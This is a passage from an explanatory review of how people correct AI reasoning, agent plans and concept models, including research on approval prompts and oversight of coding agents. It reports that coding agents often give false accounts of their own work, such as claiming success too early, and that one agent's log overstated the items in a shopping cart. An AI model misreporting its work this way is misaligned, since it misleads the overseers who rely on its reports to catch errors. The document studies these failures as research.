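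Users of many commercial products can't make such edits. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the original trace. Editing that summary wouldn't change the text the model is working from unless the software passed the edit back to the model. All three experiments therefore used models with public weights, and their results may not carry over to the strongest systems. Larger models recovered from edits more reliably in the maths experiment, so the strongest systems could be harder to mislead with a wrong step, but this result doesn't show how readily they would adopt a correct one.

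### Wrong steps that never reach the answer

Correcting an error in a model's written reasoning has no effect if the model never used the step containing it. Lee and colleagues looked for such cases by turning reasoning traces into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it draws on. They collected 1,260 traces from five models, including three reasoning models trained to write long traces. For the maths and science problems, another language model judged which steps were wrong.

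In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. Many belonged to approaches that the model had tried and abandoned. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Correcting a randomly chosen wrong step could therefore fix the answer in at most about one case in seven.

Her chances are better if she already has reason to think the answer is wrong, since a trace with a wrong answer should contain more steps of the harmful kind. Working backwards from the answer, as the mathematics student did with ReasonDiag, improves her chances further. She should also read on before she corrects anything, because the model may fix the error itself a few lines later. Where the model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the replacements. Only 5% of the original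 steps contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 20% of the replacements.

The links in these graphs describe how the text reads, which may differ from how the model computes. A language model drew most of the links, and its agreement with human annotators was fair but imperfect. The researchers also measured how much hiding one step changes the model's predictions for a later one, but this predicted the links little better than choosing the nearest steps. A step that looks unused in the text could therefore still have influenced the answer, and correcting it might have more effect than the graph suggests.

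### Adding true information to reasoning that needs it

The maths experiment and Jia and Mu's both started with correct reasoning and mostly inserted errors. A person correcting a trace instead puts a correct step into reasoning that has gone wrong. A model that recovers from an inserted error might also discard a correction, because in both cases it could be returning to its earlier reasoning.

Updates sent while a model is reasoning come closer to a real correction. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) altered maths problems, for example by changing a number, and let the model start on the altered version. Partway through, they sent an update that restored the original problem. For programming tasks, the update might add a constraint or change the starting code. The model always needed the update to get the right answer.

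Models that did well when they had the whole problem from the start often failed to adapt to an update partway through their reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. When it came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors were what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model failed to confirm the new information and work it into its reasoning.

In one kind of test, false steps did more harm when they came early. In the other, true updates worked worst when they came late. Both results make sense if the model relies on the text already written. An early error can influence many later steps, while a late update has to overcome many steps based on the old premise. It is therefore best to correct a wrong assumption as soon as someone spots it. If they find it late, deleting the steps that depend on it may work better than adding a note at the end.

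Adding a short piece of guidance to the update removed the loss on two sets of easier maths problems, but only reduced it on competition maths and programming. The wording of a message can also do harm. When the researchers told models to answer faster, more than 90% of the new errors came from models stopping their reasoning too early.

An update is not quite a correction, because the model's earlier reasoning was sound for the original problem and the update told it that the problem had changed. Someone who rewrites a step inside the trace doesn't tell the model that anything has changed. Hao and colleagues examined this difference in a small case study by placing the same instruction to leave out Lincoln in different positions. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model wrote that the user wanted Lincoln excluded. When it was inside the trace, the model treated the decision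 as its own. The model may therefore resist a silent edit less than a message, which is useful if the edit is right but dangerous if it is wrong.

Von Recum and colleagues also had their weakest model continue from the first 30% of a much stronger model's trace, after one of the usual edits. It recovered on 67.1% of problems, compared with 65.3% when it continued from its own trace, a gain of less than two percentage points. But the weak model could already solve these problems, so the stronger model's steps were not replacing wrong ones. The gain might be larger where they were.

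Tyen and colleagues (2024), as described by von Recum and colleagues, found that language models could repair a faulty trace if someone told them where the error was, but had trouble finding the first error themselves. This suggests that a person may sometimes only need to point to the faulty step and let the model rewrite it. The person then avoids the risk of supplying a wrong value, and the new text stays in the model's own style.

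Newer models need less help even with finding the error. In von Recum and colleagues' version of the same test, GPT-4 found the first mistake in 44% of multi-step arithmetic traces, and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 did so in 91%. On traces of sorting words into alphabetical order, the figures were 35% and 64%.

### What the gains from editing tools measure

Several tools let people edit a model's reasoning directly, and some have large reported gains. Vis-CoT reportedly raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. How to interpret such gains depends heavily on who made the edits and what they knew.

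Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of school maths problems, and the person editing its reasoning can solve 94% alone. If she keeps editing until the output matches her own answer, accuracy rises by 24 points, but she could have got the same result by writing her answer down. The tool adds something only if she and the model together do better than she does alone, the demanding benchmark that human–AI teams usually fail to reach.

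If the editor has seen the official answer, the result is closer to the simulated corrections of concept bottleneck models. It shows that the right edit can lead the model to the right answer, but not whether anyone would have found that edit unaided. Even telling the editor only that the model's answer is wrong can inflate the gain, because the editor then has no chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one, as any real user might.

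In Deep Interaction, the user rewrites faulty steps and the model then produces a new trace and answer. This gives the model a second attempt, which sometimes succeeds without any help. If a model fails on 30% of problems and would solve 40% of those on a second try, rerunning only the failures raises accuracy by 12 points without any correction. A fair test would therefore include a comparison group in which the model retries the same problems without corrections. The guidance that users can add for later steps should also be checked, because someone who knows the solution could put most of it there.

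Hippo, which displays the trace as an editable tree, is easier to justify when the user is steering a response towards what she wants. If the trace for a holiday plan includes the assumption that she prefers museums to hiking, she is the authority on that assumption, as the computer scientists were on their own research interests when they edited their profiles. Hippo is harder to justify for correcting factual errors. Chen and colleagues point out that Hippo and similar displays organise the reasoning but don't help to diagnose it, so users still have to find errors by reading the original text.

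ReasonDiag has the opposite gap, since it points to possible errors but doesn't let the user change them, though some of its participants asked for this. Combining flagging and editing would save effort but also make it easy to act on a false alarm. About seven in ten flags point to a correct sentence, so a user who rewrote every flagged step would change more right steps than wrong ones.

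## Correcting an agent's plans and actions

An agent that follows a wrong step can spend money or delete files as well as give a wrong answer. A person can edit the plan before the agent starts, or approve, replace or interrupt its actions while it works.

### How plans differ from concepts

The steps of a plan depend on one another more closely than a model's judgements about a bird's features do. A birdwatcher can correct the judgement about whether a bird has a striped chest without making any other judgement wrong. But suppose an agent plans to book a flight for Friday and a hotel from Friday night. If the traveller moves the flight to Saturday and changes nothing else, the hotel booking becomes wrong because it starts a night too early.

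*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* tests local corrections to plans. The researchers made 1,150 faulty plans by damaging 200 good ones, then gave a language model written instructions for repairing each. The model either rewrote the whole plan or saw and rewrote only the faulty part. On maths problems, the two methods did about equally well when the repair was to reword a step, with 86% of plans leading to the right answer after a full rewrite and 90% after a partial one. When the repair was to add a missing step, 86% led to the right answer after a full rewrite but only 13% after a partial one. The partial rewrite left the later steps unchanged, so they probably didn't use the new step's result.

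A task can also have several good plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, one task was to book a television repair. When the agent worked alone, its actions matched the researchers' reference sequence 44% of the time. When people directed its actions, the match rate fell to 12%, but the share of correct results barely changed, from 44% to 42%. Scoring only matches with the reference would have made human direction look much more harmful than it was.

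Timing also matters more, because each action changes the situation for the next one. Once the agent has paid for the Friday flight, rewriting the first step no longer helps. The traveller now needs to cancel it, and the plan never included a step for that.

### Six everyday tasks

The television repair was one of six tasks that Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju used to test both kinds of control. They divided 248 people into four groups, which could edit the agent's plan, direct its actions, do both or do neither. Directing meant approving each action before it ran, sending feedback, or choosing the action and filling in its details by hand. The tasks were simulated, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model far weaker than the models that current agents use.

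The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Three tasks began with a flawed plan and three with a perfect one.

| Task | Plan quality: original | Plan quality: after editing | Success: no control | Success: actions only | Success: plan only | Success: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
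| 3. Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one main step, but the agent carried out only one action per main step, so it always skipped a transaction. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, yet nearly nine in ten of them failed, although a tutorial had explained the one-action rule. Nobody succeeded when they could only direct the agent's actions, because it was too late to add a step once the agent was carrying out the plan.

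The alarm plan was already perfect, so editing could only leave its rating unchanged or lower it. People faced the same problem with the strong blackjack model. Across all the tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, but the agent needed those details to fill in its actions, so some deletions probably removed essential information.

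In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could direct its actions had a chance to see the wrong choice and replace it, but most of them accepted it.

Few of these differences in success were statistically significant. Editing the plan significantly raised both plan quality and success in the currency task, and significantly lowered both in the alarm task. It also significantly lowered plan quality in the repair, flight and trip tasks, and on average over all six tasks, but did not significantly affect success in those comparisons. Directing the actions significantly improved success only in the trip task, in an analysis that left out cases where editing had made the plan worse. Average success did not differ significantly between no control (54%) and both kinds of control (56%).

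The agent failed on about a third of the plans that were perfect when it started, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or produced no valid action. Editing the plans could not have prevented those failures.

Having control didn't help people judge when to trust the agent either. Every group scored 50% or 51% for calibrated trust in the plans, about what someone would have scored by trusting all six original plans. The published averages imply that people with no control trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the perfect ones. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan were significantly worse calibrated than those who couldn't.

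Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and directing actions increased effort. People were less confident about whichever stage they controlled, though some loss of confidence was reasonable because the agent failed about half the time.

### Steering newer agents

Stronger agents would probably avoid the mistake in the currency plan, but their remaining errors can be harder to see. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one case, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping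 cart when the cart held only two.

Coding agents misreport their work as well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had given a false account of its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Someone who relies on the agent's account to decide where to step in will miss these errors.

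Better displays have not yet solved the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a test with only 12 people could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy.

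Richer editing tools also had disappointing results in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*. Thirteen people repaired faulty plans, once with basic tools and once with additional ones, such as automatic merging and splitting of steps. The additional tools reduced their effort, but their plans were slightly better with the basic set. The way agents present plans may be part of the difficulty. *Waypoint* (2026) describes developers struggling to pinpoint flawed assumptions in plans that coding agents write as ordinary chat text. It offers a structured plan in which developers can challenge each assumption separately.

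### Approving actions without checking

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve those too.

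The same article describes a more informative experiment. In each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Complacency could explain this decline, but testers who approved everything quickly may also have got through more requests before the dangerous one appeared.

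The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That comparison counts only the dangerous commands that the testers and the check caught, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

People in the plan-repair study also checked less as their sessions went on, while their trust in the automatic tools grew. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the pattern over months of use is more mixed. New users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one message from the user),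 compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the work as a whole. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they watch more closely. Users who approve actions by hand can refuse a bad one, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have left long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

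Developers who read an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Reading the code can't reveal an action that leaves no trace in it, such as opening a file of passwords.

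Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey relied on developers' own accounts at a single time, so it can't show whether anyone had become less careful.

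### Whether interruptions improve the result

Most of the data on interruptions show how often they happen but not what effect they have. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of turns.

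People interrupt when something is already going wrong, so comparing sessions with and without interruptions would not show whether interrupting helps. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Stopping may have been the right decision in those sessions, but it still made them count as failures.

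Figures that seem to show a benefit have a similar weakness. Only 9% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found had a visible resolution, and 91% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer. An episode entered the data only if a developer objected, so mistakes that an agent fixed unprompted would mostly be missing. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely fix their own mistakes. The 9% figure would also leave out cases where a developer repaired the code by hand without saying so.

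OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among its researchers' successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one intervention. If failed tasks involved interventions just as often, this would be no evidence that the interventions helped. *Atria Dawn* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task, and in 76% of 588 cases they credited a person's intervention with getting the work moving again, though people may overrate their own contribution.

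The kind of help they described makes a benefit more believable. In 35% of the cases a person added context or clarified what was needed, and in another 35% a person diagnosed the problem or changed the method. A person took over the work in fewer than 1%. Much of this help was information that only the person had. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, where 20 people used a web agent. Some left a preference out of their original request, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, and added it only when they saw the agent choosing something else.

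In controlled comparisons, agents don't always make good use of what people tell them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) compared interrupted and uninterrupted runs of the same web tasks with six models. New information from the user generally improved success, but unevenly, and agents often continued on outdated assumptions. In *DeskCraft* (2026), two recent models handled specific corrections better than interruptions that required a new plan. Late updates to a reasoning trace cause similar problems. Users may therefore get better results by stating exactly what should change and checking whether later steps still depend on the old instruction.

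Taking over completely can have a much larger effect. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), letting a person take control when they saw fit raised one weak model's success on a set of programming-software tasks from 6.7% to 66.7%. The paper compared this with the agent working alone, so the person might have done just as well without the agent.

The expertise of the person who steps in probably matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% ended in verified success when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 15% when the user seemed to be an expert. The analysis compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value. But Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected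 the user. A session that was going well for other reasons could therefore have made its user look more expert.

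## Choosing when to ask a person and when to reuse a correction

If a birdwatcher is more accurate than the model only on dim photographs, she should judge only those. But she may not know where she is more accurate, and she has to notice an error before she can correct it. Developers can train the model to pass her the judgements she is likely to improve, or design the screen so that she thinks before accepting the model's value. They can also save her corrections and apply them to similar cases.

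### Models that learn when to ask

In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) built concept predictors that can defer to a person. An ordinary predictor for "striped chest" outputs either "present" or "absent". Theirs can also pass the question to a person, whose reply then goes to the answer predictor in place of the model's value. The answer predictor can also defer to a person on the final answer.

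The training objective charges a penalty for each concept:

- If the model answers, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong.
- If the model asks, the penalty is λ when the person is right and λ + 1 when the person is wrong.

Developers choose λ, the cost of asking. The model gets the lowest expected penalty by asking only when

P(person wrong) + λ < P(model wrong).

On the dim photographs in the earlier example, the birdwatcher was wrong 15% of the time and the program 40%. With λ = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.25 if the program asks and 0.40 if it answers by itself, so it should ask. With λ = 0.3, the expected loss from asking rises to 0.45, so the program should answer by itself. On the clear photographs, she was wrong 10% of the time and the program 5%, so it should never ask, even with λ = 0.

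This penalty jumps between fixed values, so ordinary training methods can't minimise it directly. Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute that rewards the predictor, on each training example, for giving the true value a high probability. If the person's recorded label was right, it also rewards a high probability of asking. A larger λ shrinks the reward for asking and adds a reward for answering when the person's label was wrong. Over many examples, training makes asking more likely where the person is usually right and the predictor is often wrong.

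They prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the original penalty, provided that the concept predictors and the answer predictor share no trainable parts. The person no longer has to find the errors among the concepts that the model passes to her, but she still has to notice any wrong value that the model keeps.

### Tests with simulated people

Pugnana and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with simulated people who gave the right value 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. The table shows the results when asking carried no penalty and the model could ask the person about concepts but not about the final answer. Each figure is an average over two slightly different versions of the training objective.

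| Person's accuracy | Concepts the model answered itself | Concept accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 88% | 82% |
| 60% | 97% | 83% | 83% |
| Nobody to ask | 100% | 84% | 83% |

The model passed everything to the perfect person and almost nothing to the least accurate one. With the person who was 80% accurate, the model and the person together judged concepts better than either did alone, but the final answers did not improve. Getting every concept right added about nine points to final accuracy. The model and this person achieved a quarter of that improvement in the concepts, which might have added two points. Each test used only 200 cases, so chance could hide a gain that small.

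Asking about every concept wasn't necessary either. With a person who is always right and λ = 0.2, the model answered about half of the concepts itself, and concept accuracy was still 98%. Final accuracy was 89%, about two thirds of the way from 83% to 92%. By the rule above, the model should ask this person about the same cases as it would ask a person with λ = 0 who is wrong 20% of the time. It answered 49% of the concepts itself with the first person and 44% with the second, so it seems to have learned the rule fairly well.

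However, these simulated people were equally accurate on every case, so the model only had to learn where its own accuracy fell below theirs. A real birdwatcher might be excellent at judging a bird's chest but poor at judging its eyebrows, and this test doesn't show how well the model would learn such a pattern.

In the test on bird photographs, Pugnana and colleagues made the simulated person's errors more realistic by drawing answers at random, based on how certain the original annotators had said they were. A model that could ask the person about both concepts and the species did no better than one that could ask only about the species. When the penalty for asking was low, both were almost perfect, but only because the simulated person named every species correctly.

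In the artificial data, the person who was 80% accurate did improve concept accuracy, so the researchers' conclusion that passing concepts to people who may be wrong brings no advantage is too broad. A narrower explanation is that the annotators were not much better than the model on the features it found difficult, some of which may have been impossible to see. For one sparrow, the model passed five of its 112 concepts to a person, including features of the underparts, which grass partly covered, and the back, which was barely visible. The person's answers still changed the output to the right species, but one chosen example is weak evidence that this happens often.

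Asking a person for the final answer can help where correcting a concept would not. In a third test, the model classified small pictures using 16 concepts that did not distinguish deer from cats. Its accuracy was about 83% when the penalty for asking was too high to make asking worthwhile. With no penalty, accuracy was 91% if the model could ask only about concepts, 92% if it could ask only for the final answer, and 98% if it could do both, while still giving 82% of the final answers itself. The researchers assumed that people judged the concepts perfectly, so the 91% and 98% figures are probably too high.

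### What the model needs to know about the person

To train a deferring model, developers need examples for which they know both the true value and what the person said, and collecting these can take a lot of labelling. If a birdwatcher has judged 100 dim photographs and got 85 right, her real accuracy on such photographs could easily be seven points higher or lower. If one photograph in ten is dim, she has to label about 1,000 photographs to provide those 100.

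Her errors also have to stay much the same, because the method assumes that later cases resemble the training data. Suppose she is right on 85% of dim photographs in the morning but only 55% late in the evening. The program, which is right on 60% of them, will keep asking her in the evening and lose five points of accuracy. If she improves with practice, it will ask too rarely. *DeCoDe* (2025) warns that rigid deferral rules can reduce performance because people differ in expertise and in how familiar they are with a task.

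If she labelled the training photographs without seeing the program's values but sees them when it prompts her for help, automation bias may make her less accurate than her record suggests. Developers could keep the two situations alike by hiding the program's value until she has answered.

Pugnana and colleagues point out two other simplifications. Their method applies the same penalty for asking a person about a concept as for asking about the final answer, although concepts are usually easier to judge. It also treats concepts as independent, so the birdwatcher's answer about the chest doesn't affect whether the birdwatcher is asked about the sides.

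### Making people think before they accept

Developers who have no record of a person's errors can still change how she reviews the model's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's quick judgement. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. The researchers tested three ways of delaying its advice:

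- Participants decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, who were probably less inclined to check the suggestions.

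*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In five other experiments it describes, with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This favours intermediate judgements that a person can check quickly, such as whether a bird has a stripe, over a reasoning trace with hundreds of steps.

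Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on plans in a newer trial, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

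The trial doesn't show that either prompt was better than no prompt. The abstract describes the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing over-reliance, and that group did accept the fewest faulty plans, while the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Under-reliance was highest in the group with no prompt, but none of the differences in under-reliance were significant.

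An additional analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, the assumptions prompt roughly halved the odds of a correct assessment compared with no prompt. But the analysis also ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse order of the unadjusted results, and it reverses whether tasks with errors were harder than tasks without them. A likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally scored right assessments as wrong in the adjusted analysis. If so, the assumptions prompt helped, but they would need to recheck the data to confirm this.

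In interviews with 12 other people, the prompts led participants to inspect steps they had previously skipped. Half preferred the assumptions prompt, and one said it had turned a vague impression into a more structured evaluation. Inspecting more steps should help with the first premise, but a person can inspect a faulty step and still think it is fine.

A prompt can also reduce over-reliance and still make people less accurate overall. Suppose a person and a model disagree 100 times, and the model is right 80 times. Without a prompt, she rejects half of the model's wrong answers and accepts 80% of its right ones. A prompt makes her more suspicious, so she rejects 70% of the wrong answers but accepts only 70% of the right ones. She avoids four errors but makes eight new ones. If researchers examined only the model's wrong answers, they would count the prompt as a success.

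People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can still give up a right answer of their own or reject a right answer from the AI. The physicians who used CORA and the larynx clinicians all answered first, and both groups sometimes made both mistakes. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so we can't tell from them whether answering first made these mistakes less common.

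### Showing and recording confidence

A model can also show a confidence score for each judgement, which helps a person decide where to look. Suppose the bird program marks 20 of every 100 boxes as uncertain, and 30% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The birdwatcher can find six of the seven or eight errors by checking only those 20 boxes. But the display may discourage her from checking the other 80, making her more likely to miss the one or two errors among them.

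The evidence that displaying an AI's uncertainty helps is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports earlier research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers if the AI expressed doubt, for example with "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. Cues about the AI's likely accuracy also raised physicians' scores in the trial of behavioural nudges. But Buçinca and colleagues found that their forcing designs outperformed two displays they classed as ordinary, one of which showed a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain.

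Recording the person's own confidence would allow a program to compare the two. Suppose the program is 70% sure that a chest is plain and the birdwatcher is 60% sure that it is striped. If both percentages are accurate, their errors are independent and stripes are as common as plain chests, the odds of stripes are

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.64,

or a probability of about 39%. The program should therefore keep its value. If she is 90% sure, the probability rises to about 79% and it should accept her correction. The sparrow program's checkboxes can't make this distinction.

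Relying on people's stated confidence works only if they know when they are likely to be right. Most participants in the bird study by Collins and colleagues knew this, but people answering the law school questions were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A developer could first check each person's stated confidence against known answers, but that again requires a record of past errors.

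### Reusing a correction on similar cases

An ordinary correction affects only one photograph, so the birdwatcher may have to fix the same mistake on the next bird. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, added a memory called CB2M that saves corrections for later use. It works in four steps:

1. When a person corrects a mistake, CB2M stores the correction along with the list of numbers that represents the image inside the concept predictor.
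2. For a new image, it computes the same kind of list and finds the closest stored mistake.
3. If the distance between the two lists is below a set threshold, it applies the stored correction.
4. Otherwise, it leaves the model's values alone.

The threshold determines how similar two images must be. The researchers set it as high as they could without making the model's answers less accurate on known examples.

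The CB2M experiments used simulated corrections that were always right. The table compares CB2M with fine-tuning, which is further training on the corrected examples.

| Task | Original model | With CB2M | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digits, few nines in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digits, misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

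The gains came from relatively few photographs. CB2M missed 87% of the model's mistakes on birds, but it applied a correction to under 1% of the photographs the model already had right. On the photographs it changed, accuracy rose from 5% to 89%.

The bird test was easy because the new photographs were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of photographs on which the model had already been corrected. Finding a similar case is harder when the next photograph shows a different bird. CB2M also needs mistakes that recur. On a standard set of digits, where the model was already 97.7% accurate, no mistakes were similar enough for CB2M to reuse a correction.

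The program can also use the memory to decide when to ask a person. If a new image resembles several earlier mistakes, the program can request a correction instead of applying an old one. On ordinary bird photographs, this method detected mistakes about as well as using the model's own confidence. It did clearly better when the training photographs contained coloured patches that indicated the species and the test photographs did not. Comparing new images with earlier mistakes can therefore catch some errors that the model makes with high confidence.

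### How reuse multiplies errors

Steinmann and colleagues assume that people give correct feedback, but warn that a malicious user could add wrong corrections that affect later outputs. An honest mistake would have the same effect. Suppose the birdwatcher mistakes the shadows of grass on a Le Conte's sparrow for streaks and switches on "striped chest". If the program then reuses her correction for 19 similar birds in grass, "striped chest" will be wrong for 20 birds instead of one.

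The table extends the earlier example of clear and dim photographs. It assumes that she overrides the program whenever they disagree, that each correction is applied to 20 photographs in total, and that each correction is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them.

| | 100 dim photographs | 200 clear photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right corrections | 34 | 9 |
| Wrong corrections | 9 | 19 |
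| Net change in right values, each used once | +25 | −10 |
| Net change in right values, each used 20 times | +500 | −200 |

Reusing corrections doesn't change the share that are right, but it makes that share matter 20 times as much. In practice, some of the similar birds would have a different chest from the corrected bird, so reusing even a right correction could introduce errors.

A stored correction is at least easy to inspect and delete. Fine-tuning spreads the effect of a wrong correction across the model's weights, which makes it much harder to remove. Steinmann and colleagues also suggest combining corrections from several similar mistakes, which should reduce the influence of a single wrong one.

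### Training on labelled reasoning steps

Developers can reuse human judgements about reasoning by training a *process reward model* on them, which scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made an influential case for this approach in 2023, using people's labels for the steps in a model's maths solutions. A developer can then use the scores to choose between solutions or to train another model, so one person's judgement can affect problems they never saw.

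The labels often record only the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that what counts as correct can become unclear after that point. A small slip can therefore produce several bad labels. If the first error is in step 3 but the reviewer marks step 6, the training data will treat steps 3, 4 and 5 as correct. Such slips are likely, since the undergraduates in Zhou and colleagues' study often failed to locate the wrong step.

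Replacing human labels with automatic ones introduces different errors. In a common method, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step gets credit if those attempts reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step gets credit if the model later corrects itself, while a right step loses credit if the later reasoning fails. *SCAN* (2025) notes that reward models trained on these labels are considerably worse than those trained on human labels.

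*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses what happens if labels are flipped at random. Suppose a reward model already judges steps as well as it can, and gives a particular step probability q of being right. The label still pushes the model's weights up or down during training, and the average squared size of that push is proportional to

q(1 − q)(1 − 4η) + η,

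where η is the share of flipped labels. For a step with q = 95%, flipping 10% of the labels makes this about 2.7 times as large. The extra movement is noise, which makes the useful signal harder to learn from.

Human mistakes may be worse than this because they are often not random. When reviewers make unrelated mistakes, correct labels for similar steps will usually outnumber wrong ones. But if most reviewers accept the same plausible, invalid shortcut, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and more labels from the same reviewers won't help.

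Wrong concept labels have a similar effect on concept bottleneck models. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate errors in the training labels made the models less accurate and harder to interpret, and made later corrections less effective. So if a developer trains a model on a birdwatcher's wrong corrections, the birdwatcher's correct ones may help less later. The damage was concentrated in certain concepts. The model's uncertainty helped to identify them, so a developer could recheck their labels first.

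Checking a correction carefully is more worthwhile if it will be reused. If three people, each right 80% of the time, judge a feature independently and the majority decides, the chance of error falls from 20% to about 10%. The two extra judgements prevent about 0.1 errors on average if the correction affects one photograph, and about two if it affects 20.
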